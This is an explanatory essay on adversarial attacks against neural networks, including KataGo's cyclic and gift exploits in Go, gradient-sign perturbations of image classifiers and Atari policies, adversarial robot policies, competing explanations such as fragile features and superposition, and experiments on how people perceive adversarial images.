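How easily a person can copy an attack may therefore indicate how wide the gap in the program's judgement is. When an attack works only with one exact shape, a person has to reproduce many details without knowing which of them matter, whereas "make the ring bigger" can be followed loosely and still work. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining left the December 2023 network with fewer weaknesses and so pushed the adversary towards one narrow attack. Yet the larger ring worked against the same network, so it still had a wide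 gap that the first adversary had not found.

### Giving away two stones

One of the new adversaries used the gift attack, which Cohen describes, instead of rings. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. Its training used 6% as much computing power as KataGo's.

The attack depends on positional superko, the form of the ko rule that applies to the whole board. Without such a rule, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. The sketch below shows how the rule can make a harmless-looking move disastrous. X is the attacker and O is KataGo.

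```
3   O O O O O O
2   X X X X O O
1   X X . O . O
    a b c d e f
```

Assume that the X stones continue to the left, where they have one eye and a few other liberties, and that the surrounding O stones are safe. With only one eye, the X group is dead. KataGo could remove all doubt by connecting its stones at e1, but instead the following happens:

1. KataGo plays c1. Its stones at c1 and d1 now have only one liberty, at e1. This is the gift.
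2. The attacker plays e1 and captures both stones.
3. The attacker's stone at e1 has only one liberty, at d1. KataGo would like to play there and capture it, but that would bring back exactly the position in the sketch, so the rule forbids it.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The attacker plays d1, which makes c1 a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

KataGo can escape if it has a strong threat elsewhere. Once the attacker answers the threat, the board has changed, so the rule allows KataGo to recapture. The attacker therefore needs a position with few such threats. Even without the rule, the gift would gain KataGo nothing, because recapturing would only return it to where it started.

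In a game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept making similar offers. At move 344 an offer brought a large dead group back to life, and at move 366 another did the same on the other side of the board. KataGo lost by 10.5 points.

Pelrine used this attack to beat the same network on 10 March 2024, while it played without search. He prepared three places where KataGo might offer a gift and kept the score close enough for one gift to matter. KataGo revived one group at move 193 and a larger one at move 215, then resigned.

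His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could still build the shapes, but KataGo no longer offered the stones. Tseng and colleagues think the attacker has to balance the whole board very finely, so that KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that area closely enough to discover what follows. Their adversary manages this at 512 visits. The same fault is therefore human-executable when KataGo doesn't search but, as far as anyone has shown, needs a machine when it does. Whether a person can carry out an exploit thus depends partly on the program's settings.

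### A missing rule or a misleading shape?

Cohen's suggestion that the network lacks access to earlier positions does not explain the gift well. When KataGo decides whether to offer the stones, the position it will later be unable to recreate is the one on the board, so a human expert could work out the danger from that position alone. The network's input marks moves that the repetition rule forbids, but only once they are forbidden, which is two moves after KataGo makes its mistake.

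In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the writer Gwern suggested that the gift and bamboo-joint attacks delay the collapse just long enough for the network to miss it. Wu replied that the gift is different because the whole sequence lasts only two or three moves, and that this is also why search corrects it more easily than it corrects rings. He had found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule.

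That is a clean test of whether the network uses the rule. The correct answer changes while the board stays the same, but the network gives the same answer, so it does not take the rule into account in these positions.

Wu's explanation is that the network overgeneralises from ordinary games, where similar shapes occur fairly often but a different order of moves makes them harmless. Which version of the repetition rule is in force also almost never affects the best move. The network has therefore learned that the shape is safe, and it treats the shape as safe even in the rare case where it isn't. This is more plausible than a general failure to understand which groups live, since the mistake depends on one shape and one order of moves. The network may still lack a concept, but it would be a much narrower one than "a group in danger".

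After Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training in February 2024, the adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero, with no wins in 200 games. The network may have learned how the rule works, or only that this shape is dangerous. Changing the rule again in the same positions would help distinguish these possibilities, as would testing the network on positions where the rule matters but the stones form a different shape. A new adversary might also find another version of the gift, as new adversaries kept finding rings.

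### What more search repairs

More search makes KataGo harder to beat with a ring, but even very deep search does not protect it. Against the undefended 2022 network, the original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance, but the overall decline is real.

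The decline does not by itself show better judgement, because a KataGo that searches more might build fewer rings, and the adversary chose its moves as if KataGo were not searching at all. Wang and colleagues therefore tested KataGo on fixed positions. An expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. They then gave KataGo more and more visits to find the right move.

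| Visits | Positions solved, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

At 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in one of the two remaining positions and a move that settled nothing in the other.

These ten positions were relatively easy because they came from an older adversary that had trained only against opponents using up to 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against opponents using up to 131,072 visits, and its attacks were harder to detect. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games from each adversary, with the final one playing against KataGo at ten million visits. KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves beforehand in the older adversary's games and 8.4 moves beforehand in the final adversary's.

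They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it one billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five.

Looking eight moves ahead is demanding even for a program that examines a billion positions. If a dozen moves at each turn seemed worth trying, there would be 12⁸, or about 430 million, lines of play to search, and looking nine moves ahead would mean more than five billion. The search also favours moves that the network already rates highly, so it may hardly examine the line that matters.

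Success with search is therefore weak evidence that KataGo has the concept. A program that knew only the rules of Go could find any capture if it could read every sequence of moves to the end, so the eight solved positions do not show that KataGo's network nearly understood them. The failures are more informative, because a person who can count liberties does not need to read out every sequence.

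### Too few rings, or no general idea?

The simplest reading of these results is that KataGo never learned a general way to judge rings. Each round of training taught it to handle certain rings, and an adversary then found others. Tseng and colleagues say that what the networks learned did not seem to "generalize smoothly" from one variation to the next.

Wu puts more weight on the training data. Ring fights differ in many ways, including:

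- the size of the ring, and whether it has a large eye, a small one or none
- whether its stones are solidly connected
- whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided
- how many liberties each group has, and whether a ko is involved

Even ten yes-or-no features would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces huge numbers of them. Rings are rare, so Wu thinks the network has many separate gaps and that each adversary finds one or two of them more or less by chance. The particular variant it finds therefore means little.

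The two readings are more similar than they first appear. The number of combinations matters only if the network has to learn each one separately. A player who can count liberties does not have to relearn how when the inner group changes from a square to a diamond. Wu himself says that the network generalises too little from ordinary fights to rings, even in some cases that people find simple. His account explains why the network never had to learn a general method that covers rings, but it does not show that the network has one.

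The two explanations do predict different results from more data. If KataGo only learns each kind of ring separately, training on more kinds should fix those kinds and not others. If it mainly lacks data, training on enough variety should help it judge new kinds correctly too, as it does in ordinary fights.

The nine rounds cannot settle this. The final network resisted all the earlier adversaries, but its training data still included games against every one of them. The ninth adversary's success against the official KataGo network is also ambiguous, because the two networks may share a faulty method or may both have seen too few rings with small groups inside.

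In a better experiment, researchers would train several copies of KataGo, each on a different number of ring types, and leave some types out of all the training, such as rings containing a ko. They would then test every copy on the missing types, using pairs of positions in which one extra liberty decides whether the ring survives. Wu's explanation would gain support if errors on the missing types fell steadily as the training became more varied. If those errors stayed high while errors on the trained types disappeared, the network would be learning each type as a separate exception.

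The shortage of data may not fully explain the fault in either case. In *ResTNet* (2024), a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers cut the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% in a test based on 24 games with ring-shaped groups. If the two networks in the comparison learned from similar games, this partial repair came from the design rather than from seeing more rings.

### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

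As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published win rates for cyclic attacks on the networks that KataGo released in 2025 or 2026. The most recent results for an adversary are against the May 2024 network. The most recent win by hand with a known date and number of visits is Pelrine's, from July 2024, against a network then seven months old.

KataGo has changed a lot since then. In May 2024 it began releasing a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because their software would have needed more work. According to the training site, two stronger networks followed in March and April 2026, and the first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August 2026. By November 2026 the highest-rated network was a transformer. The site's updates report gains in strength and speed but no tests against rings.

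The fault has probably survived in some form. Every official KataGo network that researchers attacked with a newly trained adversary up to May 2024 still lost rings, and neither greater strength nor a transformer design had removed the problem in earlier tests. But KataGo's new transformers are much stronger than the one Tseng and colleagues built, which had no special training on rings. The old win rates therefore don't reliably predict how often an attack would work now. It is even less clear whether a person could still carry one out.

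## Attacks that only a computer can carry out

Unlike the cyclic attack, most attacks on neural networks alter an input in ways that no person could work out or produce by hand. Researchers were linking such attacks to missing concepts, rather than dismissing them as noise, years before the cyclic attack was used against KataGo. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that early results suggested image classifiers were "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that is convincing on ordinary pictures but is exposed on improbable ones.

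It is wrong to call an adversarial perturbation "noise" if that means any small disturbance would have worked as well. If it means that the perturbation exploits an accident of one network and is unrelated to the data the network learned from, the term fits some perturbations but not others.

### How a computer finds the change

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a positive total means "cat", a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A photograph of a dog scores −0.3. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.005, slightly more than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

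The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change adds only 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 to the total, but together they add

$$10{,}000 \times 0.00005 = 0.5$$

and the dog now scores +0.2, which means "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their typical effect is 0.00005 × √10,000 = 0.005, a hundredth as large. Even someone who guessed the right direction for 60% of the pixels would move the score by only 0.1.

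In a deep network the effect of a pixel depends on all the others, so there is no fixed list of weights to consult. The gradient-sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear close to the picture in question:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label and *θ* the network's weights. *J* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of the change, and *ε* is the largest change allowed. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of this kind and brings the picture back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

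In one well-known example, the gradient-sign method altered a picture that a network had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence so that the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that random noise is a poor substitute for computed attacks in training. One of their networks for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of computed attacks. Training on such attacks cut this error rate to 17.9%, but training on random noise left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on how they drew the noise.

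Goodfellow et al. (2015) concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that linear classifiers do not always have this weakness, and that when they do, the pictures that fool them differ from those that fool deep networks. The linear account explains how many tiny changes to a picture can add up to a successful attack, but not why training produces a network that can be fooled by so many different combinations of changes.

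### Changed pixels in Atari games

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient-sign method against programs that played four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Each program received the last four frames as 84-by-84 grids of brightness values, 28,224 numbers in all. The attack treated the program's preferred action as the correct label and changed these numbers to make the program less likely to choose it.

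Altering each number by at most 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. An ordinary image file could not record a change this small, because its neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. No person could carry out the attack. A spectator could see the program miss the ball but could not see why.

The researchers also tried large changes to a few pixels. In one frame of Pong, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one, and the program missed the real ball. This error is easy to recognise and explain, but it is weaker evidence of a missing concept than it looks, since a human player who suddenly saw two balls might also go for the wrong one. A person with a paint program could add a fake ball to a paused frame, though not to a game in progress.

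Attacks that Huang and colleagues computed against one program also worked on others, including programs trained by a different method, though usually less well. This would be surprising if each attack exploited a chance feature of a single network.

An attack's timing can demand as much precision as its changes to pixels, and finding the right pixel at the right moment takes a computer. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used a Pong program's estimate of its prospects to choose when to attack. This did far more damage than attacking every tenth frame, although both methods altered about 120 frames per game. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, found that altering 0.01% of the input was enough to make four Breakout programs play significantly worse.

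### A blocker that never stands up

All these attackers tamper directly with the program's input. An opponent inside a game can't do that, but it can change the input by moving its own body, which the program observes. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this is enough to defeat simulated humanoid robots.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play over hundreds of millions of time steps. Researchers then stopped training the runner and trained an adversary to block it, using less than 3% as many steps. The adversary learned to fall to the ground in a contorted position and stay there rather than tackle the runner, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

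The researchers then replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The table gives the share of games the blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The runner could evidently run well, and the adversary was not physically in its way. When it could see the adversary, it failed because of how it responded to the position of the adversary's body.

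This test resembles breaking a ring on a Go board, because removing one thing makes the failure disappear. It suggests that the runner's network follows a substitute rule, using the blocker's position in a way that helps against opponents like those it trained with but hurts when that position is strange enough.

A limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games against the normal runner, even though the random blocker produced activations in the runner's network almost as unusual as those the adversary produced. The adversary's success must therefore have depended on something more specific than unfamiliar behavior.

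A spectator can recognise the error at once, since the runner collapses in front of an opponent lying on the floor. Carrying out the attack is harder, because a person would have to control all the joints of a simulated body continuously. Just lying down is not enough, as the failure of the limp blocker shows. Gleave and colleagues did not test human players.

In the sumo game, a fighter that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel stably in the middle of the ring. This is the easiest part of the attack to describe, and a person could follow it, but its success depended heavily on the victim. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, fewer than normal opponents won.

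When the researchers retrained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. A newly trained adversary then won at least as often as the old one had, but by tripping the runner, whereas KataGo's successive adversaries kept using rings. Retraining may have removed most of the runner's confusion about strange bodies, though one game is weak evidence.

### Stones that should not matter

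Go is harder to attack with tiny changes, since a stone is either on the board or not. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked instead for one or two extra stones that make no difference to the game. They added stones only in areas that already belonged to one player. They used a strong version of KataGo, running at 800 visits, to check that each stone was worth no more than a pass and that the chance of winning had changed by at most ten percentage points.

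An attack on the program's choice of move counted as a success only if the program played well on the original board but chose a move on the altered board that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 points. The good move also had to remain good on the altered board, and the bad move had to be bad on the original.

Each game had about 600,000 altered positions to search. The researchers worked backwards from the end of the game, because a stone that matters late usually matters earlier too. They also used a quick test to discard over 99% of the candidates. This search was usually more than a hundred times faster than checking every position.

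Without search, two extra stones made KataGo choose a losing move in 92% of games. With 50 visits a move, the attack still worked in 68% of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With only one extra stone, the success rate fell from 79% at 25 visits to 21% at 50. Wang and colleagues put superhuman play at around 128 visits, well above 50, and the steep decline suggests that KataGo at full strength would be much harder to fool in this way.

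People could usually recognise the errors. Three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan, judged a sample of 100 cases. They agreed that the added stones were meaningless in every case, quickly in 90% of them and after some discussion in the rest. When they could compare each case with the original board and move, they identified every losing move that a network had chosen without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search, because search had removed the crude blunders and left subtler ones.

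It took a computer to choose the two stones, though anyone could place them by hand. No opponent could force them onto the board in a real game.

Lan and colleagues found a simple cause, which is that the networks rely too heavily on the last move. In one of their examples, KataGo ignores a chance to kill a large group after two pointless stones are played. Even without search, the network finds the right reply if the last move in its input is changed to one near that group. When the researchers averaged the network's outputs for two versions of each game record, one of which ended with different moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack on the network without search fell from 84% to 58%.

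### Training a fresh classifier on perturbed pictures

None of this settles whether computed perturbations exploit accidents in a network or something it has learned from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for the latter. They call any number that can be computed from a picture a feature. In a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst change *δ* that the attacker may make:

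$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A dog's ears are a robust feature because an attacker who is only allowed to change each pixel slightly can't remove them. A faint texture that happens to be more common in pictures of dogs could be useful without being robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both, without favoring the ears.

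Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a wrong class, say "cat".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier label the picture "cat".
3. Relabel the picture "cat", although to a person it still shows a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a fresh classifier on the result, and test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

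If perturbations were accidents of the original network, the fresh classifier should learn nothing useful. The table shows its accuracy on normal pictures. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
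| Perturbed, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The fresh classifier could score 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations, which pointed to the assigned class.

The result with random labels is easier to explain another way, because a perturbation towards "cat" might add faint traces of ordinary, visible cat features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in that version. They can't explain the last row so easily, because the plainly visible features there all favour the wrong answer.

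The experiment also helps explain why attacks transfer. Networks trained on the same kind of data learn many of the same fragile features, so an attack on those features will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the perturbed pictures, and the original attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

So the perturbations contain information that the network uses, even if they look like noise to us. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a 2020 philosophy paper, reaches the same conclusion and suggests that people may miss these features because human perception is limited. On that view, the classifier's rule for recognizing cats works, but it relies partly on features that people can't see.

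### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this can't be true of every perturbation. He looked for changes that fooled one classifier *f* while ten others, trained on the same task from different random starts, still gave the right answer. His attack minimises

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

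where *L* is the loss. The first term rewards the attack for moving *f* towards the wrong label, and the second for leaving the other ten at the correct one.

These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary ones (99.6%). But they fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with consistently wrong labels. A new classifier trained on ordinary attacks got 23.7% of normal pictures right, but one trained on his attacks got only 2.5% right, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

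Nakkiran also built a task with no subtle features to find. The pictures are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight variation in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple rule could separate the two classes even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones. It then gave the wrong answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, because it had learned a sound rule for telling black from white. Further training spoiled that rule by making the network memorise the wrong labels.

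In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist. They had claimed only that fragile features are partly responsible for adversarial examples, so fixing bugs would not eliminate them. They also noted that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer to other models and that models trained on them learned nothing useful, as their account of transfer would predict. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the distinction explicit and reserves the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

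Researchers later disputed how useful the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares training methods, including some that learn from pictures without labels. According to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), the result is that the fragile features help a network learn to match pictures to labels but are not really useful outside that task. If so, they are closer to shortcuts for one task than to an alien but equally good concept of a cat.

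### Features that share neurons

Recent work offers a mechanism that does not require hidden cat textures in pictures of dogs. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the others:

$$\text{reading of feature } j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

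Here *a* is how strongly a feature is active and *v* is its direction. The product *v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>* is zero if two directions are perpendicular and grows as they overlap more. On ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. Suppose the direction for "gibbon" overlaps by 0.05 with those of 200 unrelated features, and an attacker raises the activation of each of these features by 0.05. The reading for "gibbon" goes up by 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5, although the picture contains nothing like a gibbon.

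Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps and compared it with the attacks that gradient descent found. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change large enough to alter its answer also altered the correct answer.

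The account also fits how often attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one to another. When strong correlations in the data forced all the networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. When Stevinson and colleagues forced ten classes of pictures through two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of normal pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

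Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a full-sized image classifier, they could test only the effect of training, and an indirect measure suggested that it again reduced superposition. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active features in the classifier's last stage from 126 to 351, which is consistent with attacks working by slightly changing many features at once.

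Gorton and Lewis think this could also explain why the fresh classifiers succeeded. A perturbation towards "cat" would contain a mixture of small, genuine signals that a new network could learn from. The two accounts imply different things about a classifier's concepts. If classifiers rely on fragile textures, their concept of a cat includes things that ours leaves out. If the trouble is interference, a network could have a good internal feature for cats and still misread it when hundreds of other features are slightly active.

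### How many images count as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from random pixels rather than a real picture and adjust them until a network classifies the image as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. Many of the resulting images look like noise to a person. They repeat this process to estimate the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while the network still classifies it as a cat.

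A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary classifier accepted for a given class varied in about 3,060 directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. If the accepted images fill almost the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to an image that the classifier accepts as a cat, so an attacker needs to change the picture only slightly. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets of accepted images were harder to attack, though even the most robust network accepted far more images than it should have.

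The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference between the networks and people. A person would also accept a cat photograph with faint grain in every pixel, and such images vary in all 3,072 directions, though only slightly in most. But no one would accept pure static as a cat. By the sorting test, these classifiers are very good at telling cats from dogs but very bad at telling cats from everything else. Ordinary training does little to correct this, because almost every training image belongs to one of the classes.

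### The same precision, different faults

Nakkiran's attacks and the ordinary ones he compared them with need equal precision. Both are computed from gradients and may change each pixel by at most 8/255. Yet a new classifier trained on the ordinary attacks can learn to recognize real pictures, while one trained on his learns almost nothing about them. We therefore cannot tell from an attack's need for a computer whether it exploits a regularity the network has learned or an accident of its weights. Whether the attack also works on other networks is much better evidence.

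Vulnerability to such attacks also doesn't show that a particular concept is missing. An attacker can usually get a picture classified however they like, so changing the label from panda to gibbon reveals very little about what the network has learned about pandas. Even the network that sorted black from white failed, although it had briefly had a perfectly good rule. If vulnerability proved that a concept was missing, nearly every image classifier would lack every concept it was trained on. KataGo's error is more specific because it depends on whether a ring is closed.

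A fault is harder to describe when the attack requires a computer's precision, because a person can't vary the attack by hand to see what matters. Researchers can sometimes find out with further experiments. Lan and colleagues needed a computer to find the stones for their attack, but the fault they uncovered is a substitute rule that any Go player can understand. The last move usually shows where the urgent fight is, and the networks relied on it even when it was pointless.

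## Experiments on how people see adversarial images

A network's mistake is weaker evidence of a missing concept if people make the same mistake. Someone who glimpses a coiled rope and takes it for a snake still knows what a snake is. A mistake is also less alien than it looks if people can predict it, because they must be noticing some of the features the network uses.

Researchers sometimes describe both findings as attacks "transferring" to humans, which can blur the differences between falling for an attack, predicting what it will do to a machine, and carrying it out. For example, a Go player can learn to carry out the cyclic attack and can predict that KataGo will ignore the threat, but Tseng and colleagues judge that even an amateur would hardly ever fall for it. None of the experiments below asked people to make an adversarial image, so they provide evidence only about whether people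 fall for attacks and whether they can predict the effects on machines.

### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial images fool people who see them only briefly. They computed changes that made ten image classifiers mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They gave each classifier an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on details a person would miss. The changes shifted pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, or 40 in one of the tests. Changes of this size are visible, but anyone with time to look can generally still recognise what the picture shows.

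Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a burst of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two labels. The label pairs were cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage.

The researchers added two controls, because a drop in accuracy might only mean that the changes made the pictures harder to see. In one, they turned the computed pattern upside down before adding it, so that it was just as strong but no longer matched the picture. In the other, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog.

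With the aeroplane-style pictures, people chose the attacker's label more often than the 50% expected by chance for all three pairs. They also made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on those with the flipped pattern, though not everyone did. Accuracy was lower with the attack in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair they worked on.

The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a rise in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points in what appears to be the same experiment. By comparison, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to compute them.

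Elsayed and colleagues may overstate slightly when they conclude that their pictures do not fool people who have unlimited time. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people take as long as they liked over the cats and dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with the attack, against 8.9% with the flipped pattern. They suggest that the attack may work partly by obscuring what people need to see. These errors do not show that the participants lacked the concept of a cat, because a person can have the concept and still make the mistake, as with the conjuror's vanishing ball.

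### Slight changes and unlimited time

Attacks on networks usually make much smaller changes than these. In three further experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 people, Veerabadran and colleagues set a limit of 2 to 16 brightness steps on the change to any pixel. People looked at two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted and said which looked more like a given object.

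The third of these experiments is the most informative. Both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers admit that the question seems nonsensical, but people's choices from the same pair shifted depending on whether they were looking for a cat or a truck, so they couldn't have been picking whichever version looked sharper or less damaged.

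With changes of only two brightness steps, people chose the version the attacker intended in 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the changes did so in 85.3%. To see how different these figures are, suppose that a viewer detects the intended signal in a fraction *q* of trials and guesses in the rest. The viewer then chooses the intended version with probability

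$$q + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

which makes *q* 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

The changes influenced people's choices, but nobody had to believe that the omelette was a cat. When people classified single pictures, they made few errors even with the largest changes. Still, the result is evidence that people detect some of the features these attacks use, although they give them far less weight than networks do.

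### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) measured how well people could predict a machine's answers. They told people that the machine had given surprising answers about some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. The pictures came from published attacks. Some were abstract patterns that a classifier confidently labelled as bagels or pinwheels, and others were photographs with a small computed patch in one corner. Each experiment recruited 200 people, except the one with 3D objects, which recruited 400.

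The original paper mostly reports how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used its data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average.

| Task | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
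| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| The same, but asked only "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Coloured static, choice of eight images | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| Photographs with a patch, two labels | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| 3D objects with a misleading texture, two labels | 50% | 60% | 83% |

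The last column is high partly because the bar was low. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, a group of blindfolded people would then score

$$1 - \left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48} - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{47} \approx 45\%$$

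None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half the pictures.

Still, 10% is nearly five times chance. Dujmović and colleagues found that a minority of pictures accounted for much of this result. One "abstract" pattern looked like a chain-link fence, while people did no better than chance on 21 of the 48 pictures.

In one of their new experiments, a hundred people chose among four labels for each of ten patterns. One was the network's label and the other three were drawn at random. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. Another hundred people saw the same patterns, but the other three labels now shared some visible feature with the picture. For example, the network had labeled a glowing orange curve a volcano, choosing from a thousand labels with over 99% confidence, and the alternatives given to people were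 a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across the ten patterns, agreement fell to 28.5%.

The choice of picture mattered just as much. When the researchers represented each class with the pattern people had rated least like it, agreement dropped below chance. With static-like pictures they computed to fool two networks, agreement was at chance.

So people can often narrow down the machine's answer but not identify it. They can see that an orange curve is more like a volcano than a bagel. Dujmović and colleagues chose the tempting labels themselves, so 28.5% probably understates how well people would do against typical alternatives. The result still shows that little of the original agreement depended on understanding the machine. The figure was also the same 10% whether people were asked what the picture was, with no mention of a machine, or asked to predict the machine's answer.

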